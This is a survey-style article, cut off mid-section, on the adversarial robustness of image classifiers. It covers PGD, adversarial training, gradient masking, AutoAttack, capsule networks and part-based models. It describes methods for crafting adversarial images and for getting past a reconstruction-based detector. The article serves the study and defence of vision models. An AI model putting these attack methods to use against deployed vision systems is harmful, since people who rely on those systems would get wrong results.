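# Adversarial robustness of vision systems that use language or structured geometric representations

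## Adversarial perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine learning model err. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may give the altered copy a different label with high confidence. Standard networks, meaning image classifiers trained only on images and class labels, are generally vulnerable to these perturbations.

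Some proposed remedies base recognition on more than pixels and labels. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, capsule networks encode the pose of an object's parts, and other models use named concepts, the surrounding scene or 3D shape. Experiments are needed to show whether any of this makes a model harder to fool, and they are easy to get wrong. Many published defences looked strong under a weak test and then failed a better one, so judging these models first requires a reliable way to measure robustness.

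### Budgets, accuracy and threat models

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Most work measures this distance with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight of the original steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an L2 budget can change a few pixels a lot if the rest barely change.

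On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 (L∞) and 0.5 (L2). On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, they are 4/255 (L∞) and 3 (L2). Figures under the two norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which the L∞ budget allows, gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

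Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and the number means little unless it is reported with the attack and its budget. If an attack finds no adversarial version of a correctly classified image, the image still counts as correct, although a better attack might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

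Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say every defence should specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget describes the attacker's capabilities. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the resulting scores or labels. A transfer attack can work without even that access. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and tries the result on the target. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others, even ones with a different architecture and different training data. Carlini and colleagues hold defences to the white-box standard,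 following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but one that withstands black-box attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) criticizes norm budgets, pointing out that a slight rotation produces a large distance under these norms though a person hardly notices it, while erasing a few important edges can change what a person sees but produce very little distance. He also asks why an attacker should bother to be imperceptible when nobody is checking the input. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic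 attackers too, even though passing guarantees nothing. A low robust accuracy is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show the arithmetic, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built their account of the problem on it. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. Under an L∞ budget the attacker does best by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε (or the reverse, to push the score down), so the largest possible shift is

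$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \eta \;=\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 2/255, the score can shift by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8, although no value changes by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. A logistic classifier turns the score into a probability, so a fall from +5.9 to −5.9 lowers the probability of the correct class from 99.7% to 0.3%.

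Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, noise with random signs typically shifts the output by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than the adversarial perturbation does. Performing well on noisy images is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified more than 86% of attacked digits. On a logistic classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where the formula above is exact, the best perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

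For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. (The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.) The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of that gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Many deep networks compute a function made up of linear pieces, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version do not lie on the same piece, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along random ones. This weakens the claim that near-linearity explains the vulnerability. The way many small contributions add up is still a good reason to expect vulnerability in high dimensions, but an attack that follows one gradient to the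 edge of the budget will miss adversarial images that a more careful search would find.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image within the budget around $x$.
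2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip back to the limit any value that lies more than ε from the original or outside the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the clipping,

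$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

For an L2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks the total change back to length ε if it exceeds ε. The same loop works against models that output something other than a class label, such as a description or a 3D shape, if the attacker replaces the loss with one suited to that output.

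The defender can use the same loop. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst image within the budget, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, and PGD solves it approximately for each batch of training images. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, then attacked the trained network in several ways at the same budget.

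| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a second copy trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

An evaluator who had run only the last of these attacks would have reported that the model was nearly invulnerable. The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model, and a weak substitute makes the target look more robust than it is.

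Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one class for every image. More recent models have higher clean and robust accuracy, but a gap remains between the two. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, gives 27–64% robust accuracy and 82–94% clean accuracy for its selection of CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible on this dataset, because some attacks leave an image that no longer looks like its class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts average human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%.

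### Gradient masking

PGD needs a useful gradient to follow. Gradient masking occurs when a model gives the attacker no such gradient although adversarial images still exist. The scale of a network's scores can be enough to cause it. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, and at high enough confidence the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can therefore leave PGD with no gradient to follow, without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under better attacks. Gradient masking can be unintentional.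 *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that the limits of floating-point arithmetic caused zero gradients in ordinary networks that read ballot papers.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied three kinds of defence whose design makes masking unavoidable, and showed how to attack each. When a defence contains an operation without a usable derivative, the attacker runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients backwards, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a defence randomises the input or the network, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. When a defence chains so many computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes, a change of variables can often bypass the loop that causes this. Of nine defences from the 2018 ICLR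 conference said to have white-box robustness, seven relied on masking, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

They also listed symptoms of masking. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, random sampling may find adversarial images that PGD missed, and a larger budget may not make the attack succeed more often. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is particularly suspicious, since the white-box attacker has more information. Accuracy that stays high at a very large budget is also suspicious. If every pixel value can move by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier can label correctly for every class. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which can only mean that the attack was failing.

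*Keep It Real* (2025) reports results for Hyperprior, a defence that compresses an image and reconstructs it before classification. Its accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, 48.76% under black-box PGD, and 0.98% under a BPDA attack that used a trained approximation of the compressor. The symptoms revealed the masking in this case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist misses some forms of masking, so a defence that shows none of the symptoms may still depend on masking.

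### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to keep evaluations from depending on how well people tune their attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Its main component is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At intervals, APGD halves it and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

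One APGD run uses cross-entropy. Another uses the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change this loss, so the masking trick described above doesn't work against it. The run uses a targeted version of the loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

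Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. A single model's accuracy could vary widely between attacks. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy kept 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy, 35.82% under Square Attack, and 0% under targeted APGD. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, only three points below its reported figure.

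*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein, however, proposed it only as a minimum. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searched automatically for attacks suited to each of 24 defences, and for 10 of them found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack had. AutoAttack is also designed for classifiers that return a score for each class, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that handles masking across deterministic, randomised and multimodal systems.

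A new defence therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed to break that particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Existing attacks have settings chosen for older defences, which may not suit a new one. Adaptive attacks are hard to design well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. These defences came from papers at leading conferences, and nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks in those papers. The successful attacks were simpler than the original ones, mostly plain gradient descent with a better choice of loss. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

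### Two opposed expectations

Borji gives the general form of the argument that language or geometric structure should help. People recognise objects largely by shape, edges, corners and the boundaries between surfaces, and a small perturbation leaves these nearly intact. Convolutional networks rely more on texture, which predicts labels well but is easily disrupted. Borji concludes that better training of existing architectures will not be enough and that researchers should look for different classes of models. A model that has to find a beak and wings before it labels an image "bird", or that has to match the image to a sentence, seems to be a candidate. If the added structure forces the model to use the features that people use, an attacker has to alter those features to change the label, and a perturbation of a few steps out of 255 may be too small to do that.

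This condition may not hold, because software that finds beaks is usually itself a neural network that takes pixels as input, and it may not find them by their shape. Borji counts capsule networks among the convolution-based models with a bias towards texture, even though they are designed to represent parts and pose.

Adding stages between pixels and answer may not make a vision system harder to attack. If every stage is differentiable, the chain rule gives the attacker a gradient through all of them, and PGD can run on the whole pipeline as if it were one network. Athalye and colleagues note that this often suffices against a defence that puts a differentiable preprocessing step in front of a classifier, and BPDA can handle many steps that are not differentiable. Extra stages may even make a system easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often depend on one or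 two components, so that attacking those alone defeats the whole defence. They also attacked internal representations directly, by perturbing an image until its features at some inner layer matched those of an image from another class. A part map, a list of concepts or an embedding (the vector by which a model represents an image or a text) gives the attacker another such target.

If the optimistic expectation is right, the structured model will keep clearly more accuracy under a white-box adaptive attack at a fixed budget than the same network without the structure. If the pessimistic one is right, its accuracy will fall to about the level of that baseline, showing that any earlier advantage came from masking or a weak attack. Many proposals also include adversarial training, which complicates the comparison because the robustness may come from the training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found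 several such combinations that were less robust than adversarial training by itself, because the attack used during training was too weak against the modified model to produce the images it needed to learn from. They think some versions of the ideas behind the thirteen defences may well improve robustness, but that showing this requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

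## Capsule networks, which encode the pose of parts

A capsule network is an image classifier built from units that output vectors or matrices instead of single numbers. In an ordinary convolutional network, a unit that detects beaks outputs one number, which is high where the image contains something beak-like. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output represents both whether a beak is present and its pose, which includes properties such as position, size and orientation. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known design in 2017. The length of each capsule's vector, always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present, and the vector's direction encodes the pose. Their 2018 successor stores the pose in a matrix and the probability in a separate neuron.

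*Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), explains the motivation for capsule networks. Convolutional networks usually contain pooling layers, which summarise small regions of the image and discard the exact position of features within them. Such a network may label a picture "face" even when the eyes, nose and mouth are in the wrong places. It also tends to fail on objects seen from unfamiliar angles. A change of viewpoint alters pixel values in a complicated, nonlinear way, but it alters the poses of an object and its parts linearly. One learned matrix that turns the pose of a nose into the pose of a face could therefore work from every angle.

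### Votes and routing by agreement

The network begins with ordinary convolutional layers and groups their outputs into primary capsules $u_1, \dots, u_N$. Each primary capsule then predicts the pose of every object $j$ that it might belong to, using a learned matrix $W_{ij}$:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\, u_i .$$

This prediction is called a vote. A nose and a mouth in their normal arrangement produce nearly the same vote for the pose of the face, but their votes conflict when the face is scrambled.

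Dynamic routing, also known as routing by agreement, sets the weight $c_{ij}$ of each vote by repeating three steps:

$$s_j^{(t)} = \sum_{i} c_{ij}^{(t)}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j^{(t)} = g\big(s_j^{(t)}\big), \qquad c_{ij}^{(t+1)} = \frac{\exp\big(b_{ij} + \sum_{r=1}^{t} v_j^{(r)} \cdot \hat{u}_{j|i}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(b_{ik} + \sum_{r=1}^{t} v_k^{(r)} \cdot \hat{u}_{k|i}\big)} .$$

The first step adds up the weighted votes for object $j$. The second uses the squashing function $g$ to shrink the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction, which gives the output capsule $v_j$. The third raises the weight of every vote that points the same way as $v_j$. The constants $b_{ij}$ set the starting weights. Suppose a primary capsule starts with weight 0.5 on each of two objects. If its vote for the first has a dot product of 2 with that object's output capsule, and its vote for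 the second has a dot product of 0, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. After a few rounds, often three, the longest output capsule gives the predicted class.

Many high-dimensional votes rarely agree by chance, so an attacker would seem to need to change many parts in a coordinated way. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a broader hope that pose-based features would be closer to the features people use and would make adversarial examples less effective. But ordinary convolutional layers produce the primary capsules, so a perturbation that changes those layers' outputs also changes the poses and votes. The equations above also do not prevent an attacker from computing gradients through the whole network.

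Early results were mixed. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) summarized them as showing that capsule networks resist white-box attacks better than convolutional networks do but are just as vulnerable to black-box attacks. This is a reason to suspect gradient masking, since the advantage appears only when the attacker has access to the model's gradients.

### Tests that disagree

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) compared capsule networks with convolutional networks of nearly equal clean accuracy (88.21% and 88.22% on CIFAR-10). They used four attacks with no fixed budget and measured how large a perturbation each needed. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear one and steps towards the nearest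 class boundary. The boundary attack takes a random walk along the edge of the correct class, without using gradients. The universal attack looks for a single perturbation that works on many images, and stops once accuracy falls below 50%. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. A larger number means a more robust model. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST items of clothing, and SVHN photographed house numbers.

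| Dataset | CW | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks can be fooled as easily as convolutional ones, but their results vary by dataset and attack. On MNIST, fooling the capsule network took a larger perturbation than fooling the convolutional network under all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller one under three of the four. On SVHN, the capsule network appears twice as robust under DeepFool but slightly less robust under CW and the boundary attack. DeepFool's perturbations to that capsule network averaged 0.80, while CW's averaged 0.60 even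 though CW had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder. DeepFool therefore overestimated the capsule network's robustness on SVHN.

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *RobCaps*. They tested the shallow 2017 design and DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network with fewer parameters. The baselines were ResNet20, a widely used convolutional network, and a convolutional network with the depth and layout of DeepCaps but no capsules. Under PGD, DeepCaps was more accurate than its capsule-free counterpart on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Its accuracy under PGD was also higher than ResNet20's on CIFAR-10 (37.49% against 1.41%), but much lower on MNIST (1.20% against 86.78%).

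The CIFAR-10 figures come from a perturbation budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255. Marchisio and colleagues also stopped the CW attack after at most ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, while other evaluations of capsule networks use 1,000. CW sets no limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed on nearly every image if it runs long enough. Its 86.8% success rate against DeepCaps on MNIST probably means the search ended too soon.

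To find out what dynamic routing contributes to DeepCaps, Marchisio and colleagues replaced its three rounds with one, which leaves the votes almost unweighted. This made the network harder to attack with CW. The average perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.46, and the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. They attribute the network's robustness to the capsules' hierarchical features rather than to routing. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, however, they report that accuracy fell faster without routing, so the claim that routing adds little robustness depends on the short CW runs.

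Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the models. For CIFAR-10, Marchisio and colleagues used DeepCaps and included a baseline with a similar architecture, whereas Michels and colleagues modified a different capsule design and compared it with a baseline of similar accuracy. The ranking also changes with the dataset within each study, so neither supports a general claim about capsules. Both studies ran CW on CIFAR-10, and in their direct comparisons of capsule and convolutional networks the average L2 perturbations were between 0.12 and 0.37, below the usual budget of 0.5, so both kinds of network are fragile and the disagreement is over which is slightly less so.

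An earlier black-box test adds little evidence, since it was demonstrated on only two images. *CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) describes a greedy algorithm that needs only the network's output probabilities. It repeatedly alters pixels in the busiest areas of an image, where people are least likely to notice, and keeps the total change under a perceptibility limit. On traffic signs, the capsule network resisted the attack better than a five-layer convolutional network and slightly worse than a nine-layer one. On one of the two images, the capsule network gave its top class a probability of only 0.037.

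### The vote attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp (*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, 2021) suspected that routing was obscuring the gradients, so they designed an attack that bypasses routing. They compared ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with a capsule network that uses ResNet18's layers to produce 1,024 primary capsules. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.18% for ResNet18 and 92.80% for the capsule network.

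They first attacked the capsule network with standard PGD on the lengths of its output capsules, then examined the votes. On clean images, most votes for the correct class point in roughly the same direction as that class's output capsule. On attacked images, most are nearly at right angles to it and so contribute almost nothing, while the votes for the strongest wrong class grow longer and receive more weight. A small perturbation can therefore shift the agreement among parts from the correct class to another.

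The vote attack aims at the votes themselves. Let $f_v^i(x)$ be the votes that primary capsule $i$ casts for all the classes. The attacker gives every capsule equal weight, squashes the average, and looks for the perturbation that makes the result most wrong:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log \Big\| g\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_v^i(x+\delta)\Big)\Big\|\Big),\, y\Big).$$

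The length (norm) of each class's averaged vote serves as that class's score. The attacker can maximise the objective with PGD or any other gradient method. The search leaves out routing, so routing cannot interfere with the gradient. The attacker then submits the finished image to the complete network, including routing. Gu and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) for the first three attacks in the table and an L2 budget of 1.0 for CW.

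| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Capsule network, output capsules attacked | Capsule network, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.55% | 26.21% |
| BIM (iterated FGSM) | 0.15% | 24.43% | 8.12% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% |
| CW | 0.24% | 18.91% | 6.66% |

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues quote the PGD row correctly in their survey, but most of the apparent advantage disappears once the attack bypasses the routing. A small difference in the attacker's loss can hide the weakness again. Accuracy fell to 4.06% when Gu and colleagues squashed the votes before averaging them, but it stayed at 43.31% when they averaged separate losses for each vote, because a few strong votes then dominated the gradient.

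Their transfer results also suggest masking. Adversarial images computed on a plain ResNet18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time, whereas white-box PGD on the output capsules left it 17.3% accurate. The two figures may not cover the same images, but Athalye and colleagues list a transfer attack outperforming a white-box one as a symptom of masking. Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the ResNet18 layers that both models contain. This is consistent with the concern that an attacker can ignore the capsules and target the convolutional layers underneath.

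Pose encoding did not protect the capsule network on transformed images either. Gu and colleagues shifted the test images by up to two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees. The network's accuracy on these images was 86.09% without an attack and 1.15% under the vote attack.

Adversarial training allows a fairer comparison, since both architectures then have some robustness to measure. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet18 kept 43.91% accuracy under 40-step PGD. A capsule network trained the same way kept 45.49% when the attack targeted its output capsules and 43.65% when it targeted the votes. Adding vote attacks to the training raised accuracy under the vote attack to 44.12%. On SVHN, at a perturbation budget of 0.047, the capsule network trained with vote attacks scored 34.92%, below ResNet18's 36.05%. These results give no evidence that the capsule structure adds robustness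 beyond what the training provides.

The ordinarily trained capsule network kept 4.83% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for ResNet18. Gu and colleagues do not conclude from this that it is more robust, because it has more parameters than ResNet18 and they expect better attacks to lower its accuracy further. An earlier paper by Gu and Tresp, *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020), had used standard attacks with default settings and found capsule networks with several routing methods more robust than convolutional networks.

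Papers on new capsule designs still rely on tests of that kind. *OrthCaps* (2024) reports 9% higher accuracy than the original capsule network under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.1. *MSPCaps* (2025) tests with FGSM and ten steps of BIM, and reports that its largest model keeps high accuracy as the attack gets stronger. Either robustness or masking could explain that result. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) goes further and lists "inherent robustness" to adversarial attacks among the advantages of capsule networks.

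A weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with $\gamma$-capsules* (2018) reports that accuracy on MNIST under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 was 26.61% with dynamic routing and 94.40% with SDA, another routing method. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the SDA network was still 64.04% accurate at a budget of 0.5. Accuracy that high at so large a budget must reflect a failure of FGSM.

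### Detecting attacks by reconstructing the image

Capsule networks can also be used to flag attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. The 2017 design includes a second network that redraws the input from the output capsule of the correct class. During training, this forces the capsule to hold detailed information about the image. Frosst and colleagues turned it into a detector. At test time, the second network receives only the capsule of the predicted class. If an attacker has made a 4 pass for a 3, the network has to redraw the image from the "3" capsule, and the result should be a poor copy of the input. The detector flags the image when

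$$\| r(v_{f(x)}) - x \|_2 > \theta ,$$

where $r$ is the redrawing network and $v_{f(x)}$ the capsule of the predicted class. They set the threshold $\theta$ so that 5% of clean images trigger a false alarm.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the detector in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, mainly by measuring the undetected rate, the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and escape detection. Ordinary PGD with a maximum perturbation of 0.3 fooled the capsule network on 99% of MNIST images, and the detector caught all of these.

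The redrawing network is differentiable, however, so an attacker can minimise the reconstruction error as well. Frosst and colleagues had already built such an attack, and Qin and colleagues strengthened it by alternating two updates:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y))\big),$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \| r(v_{f(x+\delta)}) - (x+\delta) \|_2)\big).$$

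The first update pushes the image towards a wrong label. The second makes the image easier to redraw from that label's capsule. The constant $c$ is the step size, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two updates. Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each model to maximize the attack's strength. The table gives undetected rates for untargeted attacks. The convolutional network in the last column has the same number of parameters as the capsule network and a matching detector, which redraws the image from the group of neurons assigned to the predicted class.

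| Dataset and budget | Capsule network, ordinary PGD | Capsule network, reconstructive PGD | Convolutional network, reconstructive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0% | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 51% | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, 0.1 | 68% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The capsule network does better on every dataset, but by very little on SVHN, the only one of the three made of colour photographs. Gu and colleagues then put the vote attack in place of the first update. On Fashion-MNIST this raised the undetected rate for the capsule network from 78.2% to 86.1%, above the 81.2% they measured for the convolutional network with the matching detector. (De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report two other figures from this experiment, 94.7% and 55.3%, as accuracies. They are the attack's success rate and undetected rate against a detector that the attacker ignored.)

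Frosst and colleagues and Qin and colleagues respond to the high undetected rates by pointing out that many of the images that get past the capsule network look like the target class. House numbers pushed towards "0", for example, often come to resemble a 0. If a person would also read the altered image as a 0, the attack has changed the digit itself and the network has made no mistake. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on convolutional networks rarely produced such a resemblance. They also found that attacks on the capsule network succeeded mostly between classes that look alike, such as shirts and T-shirts, whereas success against the convolutional networks depended much less on the pair of classes.

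This is a weaker excuse when the attack's budget, the most it may change any pixel, is large. In *DARCCC*, the budget grew by 0.01 with each step. The example images took 100 steps, by which point a pixel could take any value and the attacker could draw any digit. Qin and colleagues kept to 25/255 for their SVHN examples, which is stronger evidence, but they judged the resemblance by eye and did not report what share of the undetected images had changed class. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect at 12/255, but only for some images. Large digits and digits with thin strokes were hard to turn into a 0.

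In a follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, largely the same team (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) made the resemblance the goal. They call an attack "deflected" if its result looks to people like the target class. They trained the network so that the redrawn image gets the same label as the input, and added two detectors to the existing one. One flags an image if some other class's capsule redraws it better than the winning capsule does, and the other if the redrawn image gets a different label. They also wrote an attack against all three detectors together, and asked people to label the images that escaped detection. People often chose the target class, which they did not do for successful attacks on the baseline models.

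On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time. However, its first stage is ordinary PGD on the classifier's output, which Gu and colleagues later found to be the weaker approach against capsule networks with dynamic routing. A stronger first stage might fool the network more often, but it would take a new human study to show whether the resulting images still resemble the target class.

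The method may not extend to larger photographs. It compares images by L2 distance, which can be large even between two pictures of the same thing. It also reconstructs the whole image from the capsule of a single class, which Qin and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper "seems misguided" for typical ImageNet photographs, which contain other objects and a background.

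## Classifiers that first find the parts of an object

Unlike capsule networks, which have to discover an object's parts from class labels alone, part-based classifiers learn from training images on which people have marked the parts by hand. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of an image to a part, such as "bird head" or "car wheel", or to the background. A second stage then predicts the class from this part map. Researchers hope that an attacker would have to relabel whole regions of the map to change the prediction, and that a faint perturbation could not do this.

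Two groups independently tested the idea in 2022. One group kept every stage differentiable, so standard attacks apply directly. The other used hand-written rules to judge the part map, and these rules block the gradient.

### A part map and a tiny classifier

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) presents the differentiable design. For an object with $K$ kinds of part, the segmentation network outputs $K+1$ maps, one for each part and one for the background. A very small classifier receives only these maps, not the image. The whole model has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50, the standard network used as both the baseline and the core of the segmenter.

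Sitawarin and colleagues concentrate on two versions of the classifier, which compress the maps differently. The downsampled version converts the scores at each pixel into probabilities, so that a few pixels with extreme values cannot outweigh the rest. It then averages each map down to a 4×4 grid and passes the grids through three small layers. The bounding-box version reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in each direction. If $p_i(h)$ is the share of part $i$ that lies in row $h$ of the image, the vertical centre and spread are

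$$c_i = \sum_h p_i(h)\, h, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\sum_h p_i(h)\,(h - c_i)^2},$$

and the same formulas applied to the columns give the horizontal ones. These are smooth functions of the part map, so an attacker can compute gradients through them.

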